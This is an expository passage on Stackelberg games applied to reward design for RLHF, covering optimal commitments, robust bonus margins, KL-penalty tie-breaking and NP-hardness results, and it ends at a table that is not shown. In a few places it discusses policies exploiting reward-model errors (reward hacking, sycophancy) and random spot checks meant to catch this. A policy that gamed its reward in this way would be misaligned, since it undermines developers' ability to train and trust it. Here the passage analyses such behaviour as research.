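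The example has a strong equilibrium, in which the leader plays 50–50 and the follower plays Right, but no weak one. A pessimistic leader can get arbitrarily close to 2.5 but has no best choice of $p$, because the worst-case payoff drops to 0.5 at $p = 1/2$. The second formula therefore uses a supremum, the value the leader can approach, instead of the maximum used in the first.

Both values are 2.5 here, and von Stengel and Zamir proved that the two agree for almost all payoffs. This is the usual defence of optimistic tie-breaking, since a leader who distrusts the follower can adjust the commitment slightly and lose almost nothing. But Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, point out that equal values do not make the optimal commitment safe. They call a strong equilibrium *unstable* if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If both players'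 payoffs are drawn at random from continuous distributions, then with probability one the best commitment is stable if it is a single action and unstable if it is a mixture.

As long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff is linear in the probabilities, so the leader can shift probability in some direction without loss until it either plays one action for certain or makes the follower indifferent. A best commitment that mixes actions must therefore make the follower indifferent, and the follower's other reply is almost always worse for the leader. Bulinski and colleagues also show that the leader's loss from that other reply is rarely small. With leader payoffs drawn uniformly between $-W$ and $W$, the chance of a mixed optimum where the other reply lowers the leader's payoff by at most $\Delta$ is at most proportional to $\Delta/W$ for large $W$.

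Choosing $p = 0.49$ removes the tie, but the follower then loses only 0.02 by playing Left, so a slightly careless follower could still play it and lose the leader 2 points. To be safe against a follower that might forgo up to $\delta$, the leader needs $1 - 2p > \delta$, which brings its payoff down to just under $2.5 - \delta/2$. A margin of 0.2 therefore lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.1. That seems a small loss for protection against a policy trained by gradient steps, which stops a little short of its optimum. The leader does need room to adjust, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limited reward budget can rule the adjustment out.

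### Computing the best commitment

The leader can choose from infinitely many probability distributions over its actions, so it can't try them all. Searching a grid is also slow, because ten actions with probabilities in steps of one percent give over four trillion distributions.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a much faster method in 2006. For each follower action $b$, the leader asks which commitment would be best among those that make $b$ a best response:

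$$\max_{\sigma}\ \sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_L(a,b) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \sigma(a)\big[u_F(a,b)-u_F(a,b')\big]\ge 0 \ \text{ for every } b',$$

where the probabilities $\sigma(a)$ are non-negative and sum to one. This is a linear program, because the objective and the constraints are all linear in the probabilities. The leader solves one such program for each follower action and keeps the best result. In the example there are two:

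- For Right, the leader maximises $2+p$ subject to $p \le 1/2$, which gives 2.5.
- For Left, the leader maximises $p$ subject to $p \ge 1/2$, which gives 1.

Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time (the work grows only as a power of the problem's size), so the best commitment is easy to find. Conitzer notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. Because the inequality in the constraint allows ties, the leader can assume that the follower will break them in the leader's favor. According to *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games*, the pessimistic version, in which the follower breaks ties against the leader, is also easy with one follower, but both versions become hard even to approximate when two followers play a Nash equilibrium between themselves.

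In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk merge the separate programs into one. This leads to a short proof that commitment gives the leader at least as high a payoff as any correlated equilibrium. The merged program has the constraints that define a correlated equilibrium, except those requiring the leader to be willing to follow its own signal, and removing constraints can't lower the best achievable payoff.

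All this assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. Suppose instead that the leader must choose one $p$ without knowing which of two types of follower it faces. The first type has the payoffs in the table. The second gets 3 from Up-Left instead of 1, so it prefers Right only when $p$ is below $1/4$. If indifferent followers choose the action that is better for the leader, both types play Right at $p = 1/4$ and the leader gets 2.25. At $p = 1/2$, the leader gets 2.5 from the first type but only 0.5 from the second, which plays Left. The riskier commitment, $p = 1/2$, is therefore better only if the probability of facing the first type is above 87.5%.

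The leader can still solve a linear program for every combination of replies. With two actions and two types there are four combinations, but with ten actions and twenty types there are $10^{20}$. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case in polynomial time. Accepting an approximate answer does not help much either. In *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to*, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) describe their results on approximation as mostly negative. They had more success with a leader who learns the follower's payoffs by trying commitments and observing the replies.

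NP-hardness describes the worst case, and people do solve useful instances. For example, Los Angeles International Airport has scheduled security patrols with software based on Stackelberg games.

A developer who trains both the reward model and the policy knows the policy's objective, but someone who publishes a reward model for others does not know which base policy they will start from or how weak a penalty they will choose. This can matter a lot, as it did for the two policies that Wang, Du and colleagues trained on the same Llama proxy. Letchford and colleagues suggest trying out commitments, which here would require a training run for each one.

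### A frozen reward model as a commitment

A frozen reward model is a binding move, but RLHF is otherwise quite unlike the matrix game. A reward designer sets the policy's payoffs, while the leader in the matrix game has to take the follower's payoffs as given.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study an intermediate case where the leader commits to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. Finding the best such commitment takes polynomial time in some settings and is NP-hard in others. Payments would not help in the example, because a leader who wants to play Up with probability $p$ above one half and still get Right has to pay the follower $2p-1$ on average, which is twice what the leader gains from playing Up more often.

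An RLHF designer, by contrast, gives up nothing by offering more reward, because reward is only a number in the training procedure. If payments were free in the matrix game, the leader could always play Up, promise the follower slightly more than 1 for Right, and collect 3. A reward designer could similarly attach a huge score to the best response, but only if the designer knew which response that was. The designer's main difficulty is therefore not knowing $U$, a problem the matrix game leaves out.

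A reward designer also has less reason to break the commitment. The leader in the matrix game is tempted to switch to Up because its own action affects its payoff. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, measured this temptation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A leader that could tell when the follower was still choosing its response pretended to cooperate and then defected, which earned it 0 per round instead of −0.8. True utility depends only on what the policy writes, so changing the reward after training would gain the designer nothing by itself. (Retraining the reward model during policy training does break the commitment.)

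Randomising has no obvious counterpart in RLHF. If a developer picks one of several reward models at random and then trains on it, the policy responds to the model picked, as the follower did when it could see the coin. The average result can't be better than that of the best single model. The leader in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* likewise gains nothing from randomising, because the follower sees the leader's response. If the developer instead draws a new reward model for every response, the policy optimises the average score, which the developer could have used as an ordinary reward.

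The nearest equivalent is probably a random check. An attacker may know how often guards patrol a terminal without knowing where they are today, and a policy in training likewise has no information about which responses someone will check. The spot checks that Wang, Du and colleagues tried work this way. Take reward model 1 from the three-response example, which scores the worthless answer C at 2 and the best answer A at 1. Suppose a check happens with probability $q$, replaces the score with the true utility, and subtracts a fine $f$ if the score was much too high. The expected score of C is then $2(1-q) - qf$, while A still gets 1. Without a KL penalty, training favors A once $q$ exceeds $1/(2+f)$. The developer must therefore check more than half of all responses if there is no fine, but only a little over 10% with a fine of 8. This takes far fewer true judgments than scoring every response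 correctly.

### The final policy or the whole training path

In the matrix game the follower finds its best response at once, but a policy needs many training steps to do so. The leader could optimize only for the follower's final response, or also for what happens while the follower adapts. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by training leaders with reinforcement learning in two-phase episodes. The follower first adapts to the leader's policy, and the leader then plays against the adapted follower.

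The leader has to learn from the first phase as well as the final play. In one test, the leader plays 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The follower sees one sampled action and copies it. The leader then draws a fresh action and receives twice the follower's action minus its own, so its expected payoff is $2p - p = p$ and it should always play 1. A leader that learned from both phases reached an average payoff of 0.989. One that learned only from the final play reached 0.011, because its updates included the penalty for playing 1 but not the effect on the follower, and so pushed $p$ toward 0.

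Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested whether the leader's score should include rewards from the first phase. They used a coordination game in which the leader prefers that both choose A and the follower prefers that both choose B.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 0.001 | −c, 0 |
| Leader plays B | −c, 0 | 1, 2 |

The penalty $c$ was either 0 or 5. If the leader commits to A, the follower's best response is A, but it gains only 0.001 by matching, which they chose in order to slow its learning. The follower had ten practice games to adapt before one final game. With 25 training runs per condition, the leaders reached these payoffs in the final game:

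| | Practice rewards excluded | Practice rewards included |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 in all 25 runs | 2 in 5 runs, 1 in 20 runs |
| Penalty of 5 | 2 in all 25 runs | 1 in all 25 runs |

Including the practice rewards made most leaders commit to B, the worse choice for the final game. A leader that commits to B and faces a follower that matches every time collects 11 points over the eleven games. To beat that by committing to A, the leader needs the follower to match in at least five of the ten practice games if there is no penalty, and in at least nine if the penalty is 5. A follower that learns slowly can therefore leave A with a lower total than B, even though A is the better commitment once the follower has learned.

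*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) had already given the corresponding conditions. If a learning procedure computes the follower's best response to each leader policy and scores the leader only against that response, its optimal solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Scoring the leader while followers are still learning removes this guarantee. Gerstgrasser and Parkes accept, however, that the leader's total reward, including reward earned while followers learn, may be the right objective when the leader cares about what happens during learning, for instance when the followers are people.

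A reward designer will usually care about the final policy. Developers discard most intermediate versions of a language model, and a bad answer halfway through training harms nobody if no one relies on it. The intermediate versions would matter if the model learned from live users or acted on real systems during training.

Training often stops early, so the final policy may differ from the best response. *Stackelberg POMDP* allows for this by letting the follower be any fixed learning procedure, even one that stops before it reaches an optimum. In RLHF, the designer should therefore anticipate the policy that the planned training run will produce. Under reward model 1, for instance, whether the policy favours A or C depends on the length of the run. A designer who doesn't know when the run will stop is in much the same position as a leader facing several types of follower, and needs a reward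 that works for all the likely stopping points.

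## Designing rewards for an agent that may break ties the wrong way

In the matrix game, a leader who distrusted the follower could adjust the commitment slightly and lose almost nothing, but a reward designer may not have room for that adjustment. Wu and colleagues study a leader who adds bonuses to the rewards of a follower in an MDP. The bonuses can't be negative, can go only in certain states, and can't total more than a budget $C$. The motivating case is computer security, where a defender plants decoys that look valuable to an attacker. The leader's payoff is therefore the expected number of visits the follower makes to the bonus states, with later visits discounted.

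### A tie at the limit of the budget

In one example, the follower has four moves on a four-by-four grid. It can reach one of two goals, worth 3 and 2, and must stay at the one it reaches. The leader can place a bonus $x$ on a single square, which is on the way to the goal worth 2. A follower that visits this square has too few moves left to reach the goal worth 3. The leader gets 1 if the follower visits the bonus square and 0 otherwise.

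| Bonus $x$ | Follower's payoff via the bonus square | Follower's payoff from the better goal | Leader's payoff, optimistic | Leader's payoff, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 3.01 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of exactly 1, the leader can get at most 1 under optimistic tie-breaking and 0 under pessimistic tie-breaking. The two values differ here, unlike in the matrix game, because the follower strictly prefers the right path only if the bonus is above 1, which exceeds the budget. Raising the budget to 1.01 removes the problem.

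Even a leader with an unlimited budget can end up at a tie if bonuses cost something. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, subtract the cost of side payments from the leader's payoff and assume that followers break ties in the leader's favour. If a leader in the grid example made the same assumption and paid a small charge per unit of bonus, it would offer exactly 1, since anything more would seem wasteful. If the follower then broke the tie the other way, the leader would have paid for nothing.

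### Bonuses with a margin

The usual remedy is to change the reward slightly until the follower has only one best response. Wu and colleagues show that this can be impossible. If they remove an obstacle from the grid, there are two routes through the bonus square to the goal worth 2, and two routes to the goal worth 3. Routes to the same goal always give the follower the same reward, so no bonus can make the best response unique.

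This kind of tie is harmless, though. With a bonus of 1.01, the follower is indifferent between the two routes through the bonus square, and the leader gets 1 from either. The leader only needs all the follower's best responses to be equally good for the leader.

To find bonuses with this property, Wu and colleagues describe the follower's behaviour by its *occupancy measure* $m(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the follower takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each behaviour has an *allocation region*, the set of bonus vectors for which it is a best response. An *interior-point allocation* is a bonus vector strictly inside such a region, meaning that for some $c>0$ the behaviour remains a best response after any change to the bonuses whose absolute sizes add up to at most $c$. The largest such $c$ is the *margin*. In the first grid, taking the route through the bonus square is a best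 response whenever $x \ge 1$, so a bonus of 1 has no margin and a bonus of 1.01 has a margin of 0.01.

An interior-point allocation is *optimal* if the behaviour gives the leader the best payoff possible under optimistic tie-breaking. The leader then gets that payoff however the follower breaks ties. To see why, suppose that $m_1$ is the behaviour the leader wants and that another best response, $m_2$, gives the leader less. Now lower every bonus by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Each visit to a bonus state earns the follower $\varepsilon$ less, and the leader's payoff $u_L$ counts exactly these visits, so the follower's payoffs become

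$$u_F(m_1)-\varepsilon\,u_L(m_1) \quad\text{and}\quad u_F(m_2)-\varepsilon\,u_L(m_2).$$

The two behaviours were tied before the change, and $m_1$ loses more because it makes more visits, so $m_1$ is no longer a best response, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The original bonuses were therefore on the edge of its region, which contradicts the assumption that they were inside it.

The margin also protects a leader who is wrong about how the follower perceives the bonuses. If the errors add up to less than the margin, the leader's payoff doesn't change.

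Wu and colleagues prove that an optimal interior-point allocation exists exactly when the leader can reach the best optimistic payoff without spending the whole budget. They also prove that if any allocation of bonuses secures this payoff however the follower breaks ties, then an optimal interior-point allocation exists too. A leader can therefore search only for interior points without missing the chance of a robust solution, although some robust solutions lie on an edge. For instance, if both routes in the grid have a bonus square, the leader gets 1 even when the follower is indifferent between them.

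These guarantees depend on the leader caring only about visits to bonus states. In another example, the leader wants the follower to pass through a certain square but can place a bonus only at a destination beyond it. Two routes lead to the destination, and only one passes through the square. A bonus of 0.5 is well inside the allocation region for the desired route, but the follower is indifferent between the routes, so the leader may get nothing.

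For general objectives, Wu and colleagues therefore require the best response to stay the best under small changes to the reward of every action in every state. This makes the best response unique, but they leave open when such a reward exists. An RLHF designer also has a general objective, but can at least score every response directly, so the desired behaviour is not out of the reward's reach in the way the square was.

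### Followers that are not quite optimal

A margin helps with imperfect followers as well as with ties. Wu and colleagues consider a follower that maximises its reward plus $\tau$ times the entropy of its action choices, where entropy measures how random the choices are. Such a follower mostly chooses good actions and chooses worse ones with small probability. If the leader has used an optimal interior-point allocation, its payoff is at least

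$$\left(1-\frac{2\tau\log|\mathcal A|}{b\,(1-\gamma)}\right)v^*.$$

- $v^*$ is the leader's payoff when the follower is perfectly rational.
- $\tau$ is the amount of noise, and the bound approaches $v^*$ as $\tau$ goes to zero.
- $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $\log|\mathcal A|$ is the highest possible entropy of a single choice.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the total weight of all the time steps.
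- $b$ is the reward the follower would lose by switching from a best response to the best deterministic policy that isn't one.

The entropy term adds at most $\tau\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$ to the follower's objective, so the follower won't give up more reward than that to be random. (The 2 appears because the proof uses a bound twice this large.) Each unit of probability that the follower puts on policies outside its best responses lowers its reward by at least $b$, so dividing the most reward it would give up by $b$ limits that probability. The rest of the time, the follower plays a best response and the leader gets $v^*$.

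With four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $b = 1$, the leader keeps at least 72% of $v^*$ at $\tau = 0.01$ and 97% at $\tau = 0.001$. Above about $\tau = 0.036$ the bound is negative and therefore useless.

Wu and colleagues compared the bonuses with the largest margin with those from a standard solver, which stops at any optimistic optimum. Designing bonuses is NP-hard in general, but these problems were small. One test used a simulated network with one real target, two decoys and a budget of 4. The solver put a bonus of 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other. The largest-margin solution put bonuses of 2.667 and 1.333 on the two decoys, for a margin of 1.333. The defender's payoffs were as follows.

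| Attacker | Standard bonuses | Largest-margin bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, breaks ties for the defender | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Almost exactly optimal, worst case for the defender | 0.248 | 0.655 |
| Noisy, $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.446 | 0.655 |
| Noisy, $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.407 | 0.583 |

The two solutions look equally good against a rational attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour, but the largest-margin solution can still do poorly under heavy noise. On a ten-by-ten grid with $\tau = 0.1$, it earned the defender only 0.001, whereas a defender who knew $\tau$ could have earned 0.194. The leader therefore still has to anticipate how the actual follower will respond, even with a margin around a perfect optimiser's response.

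A more cautious leader can plan for the worst case instead of an average over noise. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies matrix games in which the follower may choose any response whose payoff is less than $\delta$ below its best, and assumes it picks the one that is worst for the leader. The leader's loss depends on the *inducibility gap* $\Delta$, the largest number such that the leader can make any chosen action better for the follower than all the others by at least $\Delta$. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ is less than $\Delta$, the leader can get within $\delta/\Delta$ of its payoff under optimistic tie-breaking.

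The proof starts from the best optimistic commitment and mixes in, with weight $\delta/\Delta$, a commitment that makes the desired reply better than the alternatives by $\Delta$. The desired reply then beats the alternatives by at least $\delta$. In the earlier game of Up and Down, $\Delta$ is 1, and this mixture is the same small shift away from 50–50 that protected the leader.

The simple mixture isn't always the best robust commitment. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best one closely is NP-hard, whereas the ordinary problem can be solved in polynomial time. They also construct a game in which the optimistic commitment and the most cautious one, which assumes the follower could do anything, are both worse than the best robust commitment by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

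Wu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their bonuses. Against a follower that may give up $\delta$, the leader gets at least $(1-\delta/b)\,v^*$. In the first grid, $b$ is the bonus minus 1, so a follower willing to give up 0.02 can take the wrong path 20% of the time if the bonus is 1.1, but only 4% of the time if it is 1.5.

### How a KL penalty breaks ties

The policy in RLHF resembles Wu and colleagues' noisy follower, except that the KL penalty pulls it towards the base policy and not towards random choice. The penalised optimum is unique, and dividing its closed form for one response by that for another gives

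$$\frac{\pi_r(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, uses this formula to show how a reward that ranks two samples in the wrong order makes the worse one more likely. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two responses keep their base-policy odds at any $\beta$. The base policy therefore breaks the tie, and the result usually lies between the optimistic and pessimistic cases.

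Rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one often produce ties. Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that without a penalty, every mixture of correct answers is optimal, including one that always gives the same answer. With a penalty, the optimum approaches the base policy restricted to correct answers as $\beta$ goes to zero. In Dymetman's example, the base policy gives three correct answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and wrong answers the rest of the time. In the limit, the three probabilities become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keep the same proportions but sum to one.

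The grid example shows how this changes the designer's problem. We treat each path as one response and assume the base policy takes either the path through the bonus square or the path to the better goal. With $\beta = 0.1$, the leader's expected payoff is as follows.

| Bonus | Base policy takes the bonus path 50% of the time | Base policy takes it 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.004 |
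| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

The leader's payoff no longer jumps when the bonus reaches 1. A bonus slightly below 1 still earns the leader something, but one slightly above 1 may achieve very little if the base policy rarely takes the right path. A budget of 1.01, which solved the problem for a perfect optimiser, achieves almost nothing here.

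A tie matters to the designer only if the tied responses differ in true utility. The sycophantic answers in Wang, Du and colleagues' experiment were nearly such a case. If the base policy breaks ties, that would explain why the policies did not become noticeably more sycophantic, but it would also mean that equal scores can't remove a bad habit the base policy already has.

Nor does a weaker penalty help a good response that is rare. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, propose changing the reward instead. Setting the two probabilities in the formula equal shows that the rarer response needs a reward advantage of

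$$r(x,y_{\text{rare}})-r(x,y_{\text{common}})=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{common}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{\text{rare}}\mid x)}.$$

If one response is 99 times as common as the other and $\beta$ is 0.1, the advantage is 0.46. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good but rare responses in this way, and report more varied answers from language models with no loss of quality. In this small example of an anticipating reward, two equally good responses get different scores because the designer has accounted for how the policy will react.

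### Near-ties and unfinished training

A learned reward rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so near-ties are more common than ties. Whether a small difference matters depends on $\beta$. A reward lead of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the odds by $\exp(\varepsilon/\beta)$:

| Reward lead $\varepsilon$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
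| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 148 | 5 × 10²¹ |

GX-Chen and colleagues give $\beta = 0.001$ as an example of a weak penalty. At that value, a reward lead of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so an error too small to show up in a validation score could determine which answer the policy gives.

The formula also shows how large a margin the designer needs. Suppose that the responses the designer wants have a total base probability of $q$ and that every other response scores at least $b$ lower. The other responses then make up at most

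$$\frac{1-q}{q}\,e^{-b/\beta}$$

of the optimised policy's output. To keep them below 1% when $q$ is 0.01, a margin of $9.2\beta$ is enough, or 0.92 at $\beta = 0.1$. When $q$ is one in a million, the margin has to be about twice as large.

Multiplying all rewards by ten widens the margins between responses, but it has exactly the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, and it amplifies the reward model's errors along with its correct distinctions. Under reward model 1 from the three-response example, it would increase C's lead over A as well as A's lead over B. A useful margin has to separate good responses from bad ones, so the designer needs to know something about $U$ to create one.

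This analysis describes the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. A language model may be unable to represent the optimal distribution, and the policies it can represent may break ties differently. Dymetman compares two such policies in the example with five answers. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the base policy's proportions among correct answers. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the penalised objective. If the reward model had wrongly scored that policy's most common answer as correct, the result would be close to the pessimistic case.

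Training without a KL penalty can also widen the gap in probability between tied responses. In Shang and colleagues' simplest setting, the more common of two equally high-scoring responses gets the larger increase. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of loss of diversity to the objective itself. It argues that a KL penalty counteracts the loss without removing its cause, and only if the developer tunes the penalty carefully.

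Near-ties also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over the policy's own responses. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this minimum time ten times longer. Developers usually train against a reward model for only a few passes over the prompts, partly to avoid reward hacking, so a slow start can determine the result.

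The paper tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with another reward model as the ground truth. One reward ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards, including one that ordered only 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Across all the rewards tested, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate rewards and could fall.

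The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. A reward model can clearly separate the likely answers of one language model but score those of another almost identically. In further experiments with several language models and four public reward models, which reward model produced the highest true reward depended on the language model.

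## Limited bonuses and forbidden actions: when the best reward is hard to compute

Wu and colleagues could compute the bonuses with the largest margin because their grids and networks were small. On larger problems, finding the best reward can be hard even for a leader who knows exactly how the follower will respond, because several versions of reward design are NP-hard. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) informally defines NP as the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer could decide in polynomial time if it could guess the solution and only had to verify it. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would make it possible to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

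### Buying behaviour with a fixed budget

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, study a leader who can add non-negative bonuses to the follower's reward for any action in any state, up to a total of $B$. The leader receives its own reward for each action the follower takes, and a follower that is indifferent between options picks the one the leader prefers. In one of their examples, the leader is a navigation app that can offer drivers coupons to try quieter roads.

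They prove that the leader's problem is NP-hard by showing that it contains the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with the highest total value without exceeding a limit on total weight. In their construction, the follower first moves at random to one of several equally likely states. In state $i$ the follower can refuse, which gives both players 0, or agree, which gives the follower $-c_i$ and the leader $v_i$. The follower agrees only if the bonus is at least $c_i$, so each state is an item with weight $c_i$ and value $v_i$ that the leader can choose.

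Take three states with costs 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 6.

| States where the leader covers the cost | Bonuses needed | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 10 |
| all | 9 | 13 |

A budget of 6 buys a value of 9, but a budget of 5.9 buys only 7. (The leader's expected payoff is a third of the total value, because the follower reaches only one of the three states.)

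Suppose the leader offers 2 in state 1 and 4 in state 3. Lowering the second bonus to 3.9 makes the follower refuse in state 3, so the leader loses the whole 6, while raising it to 4.1 gains the leader nothing. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that arbitrarily close bonuses can therefore lead to very different payoffs, and that the usual techniques for bilevel optimisation don't work here. Gradients don't help because the leader's payoff is flat everywhere except at the jumps.

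With one state, the jumps are easy to handle because the leader only has to check whether the required bonus fits the budget, but several states must share that budget, and simple rules for dividing it can fail. States 1 and 3 offer 1.5 units of value per unit of bonus and state 2 offers 1.33, so a leader with a budget of 7 who chooses the states with the highest ratios first gets a value of 9 and has 1 unit of bonus left over. Choosing states 2 and 3 would have given 10. The leader could check all eight combinations of three states, but sixty states have more than $10^{18}$.

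A KL penalty makes the follower's response change smoothly with the bonus, but the leader's problem is still hard. If the base policy agrees half the time in every state, the follower agrees to a bonus $b_i$ with probability $\sigma((b_i-c_i)/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the leader offers bonuses of exactly 2 and 4 in states 1 and 3, the follower agrees only half the time in each, for a value of 4.5. The best use of a budget of 6 is now to offer bonuses in states 1 and 2 that exceed the cost of each by about half a unit, for a value of 6.95. But suppose all costs and values are whole numbers and the leader has an extra half unit to spread over the states it chooses. If $\beta$ is small enough, the follower refuses so rarely in those states that solving the smoothed problem would still solve the knapsack problem. For this to hold, $\beta$ has to shrink only slightly faster than one over the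 number of states.

The model goes back to Zhang and Parkes (2008), *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, who had in mind teachers giving gold stars and firms offering discounts. Their proof of NP-hardness also uses the knapsack problem, but their follower decides on the items one at a time, and their budget limits the bonuses the follower can expect to collect. They wrote the problem as a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and used those variables to represent which action the follower takes in each state. Their experiments went up to 20 states and 5 actions.

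A leader that already knows which policy it wants has a much easier task. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) finds the bonuses for a given policy with an ordinary linear program. The hard part is choosing which of the many affordable policies to pay for. Zhang and Parkes left open one version of the problem, in which the leader has no spending limit but subtracts the cost of the bonuses from its payoff. The knapsack argument doesn't settle it, because without a shared limit the leader could buy every item worth more than it costs.

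### Getting close to the best bonuses

Ben-Porat and colleagues give approximation algorithms for two kinds of MDP in which finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard.

One algorithm handles trees, in which only one earlier state leads to each state, though the outcome of an action may be random. The knapsack construction is a small tree. The algorithm starts from the final states and works back, recording the best payoff that the leader could get from each state with each amount of budget, in small steps. This might seem to require recalculating the follower's preferences whenever a bonus further along the tree changes. But a leader who pays the minimum makes the follower exactly indifferent each time, so every state remains worth the same to the follower as it was without bonuses. The price of getting action $a$ in state $s$ is therefore always

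$$Q(s,a_0)-Q(s,a),$$

where $a_0$ is what the follower would do without bonuses, and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected total reward, also without bonuses, if it takes $a$ now and then returns to its usual policy.

For any $\alpha > 0$, the algorithm gives the leader at least the best payoff possible with budget $B$, but the leader may have to spend up to $(1+\alpha)B$. Allowing this overspending handles the jumps in payoff. In the example, a leader with a budget of 5.9 who can overspend by 2% has enough for the bonuses that yield a payoff of 9, although the algorithm guarantees only 7.

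The running time grows in proportion to $|A||S|k(|S|/\alpha)^3$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $k$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one state. This is polynomial but can still be slow. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the expression comes to $2\times10^{16}$.

The other algorithm allows several routes to the same state but requires each action in a given state to always lead to the same next state. A policy then amounts to a path. With a budget of $B$, the leader can induce a path exactly when the follower's payoff from it, before bonuses, is at most $B$ less than from its favourite path. In one example, the follower's favourite path gives it 8 and the leader 2. Another path gives them 7 and 3.5, and a third gives them 6 and 5. A budget of 1 therefore raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5, and a budget of 2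 would raise it to 5.

Finding the best path within the bonus budget is as hard as finding the shortest route through a network under a weight limit, which is NP-hard. The algorithm rounds all rewards to multiples of a small $\varepsilon$ and works backward from the last step. At each state it keeps only the pairs of payoffs that no other pair beats for both players. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, it keeps at most about $2H/\varepsilon$ pairs in a process with $H$ steps.

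If the rewards are already multiples of $\varepsilon$, the answer is exact. Otherwise, the leader may need a budget of $B + H\varepsilon$ to come within $H\varepsilon$ of the best payoff for $B$. With five steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means 0.05 more budget and at most 0.05 less payoff. Ben-Porat and colleagues compared the algorithm with an exhaustive search on 10,000 random five-step processes, and on average it did better than this guarantee at every $\varepsilon$ they tried. They leave for later work MDPs that have both random outcomes and merging routes.

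### Steering a follower away from forbidden actions

A designer may care less about getting one particular behaviour than about ruling some actions out. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, start from an existing reward $\bar R$ and look for the smallest change that keeps the follower away from forbidden actions. In its simplest form, the problem is

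$$\min_R \|\bar R - R\|_2 \quad\text{subject to: every policy within } \epsilon \text{ of optimal under } R \text{ avoids the forbidden actions.}$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all state-action pairs. The policies are deterministic, and a forbidden action counts only in states that the policy reaches. Because the condition covers every near-optimal policy, the designer is protected even if the follower breaks ties unfavorably or stops slightly short of the optimum.

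Banihashem and colleagues prove that even a rough approximation is NP-hard. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell problems that need a change of at most $\xi$ from problems that need a change of more than

$$\xi\sqrt{(|S||A|)^{1-p}},$$

unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time solution. The table gives the size of this factor.

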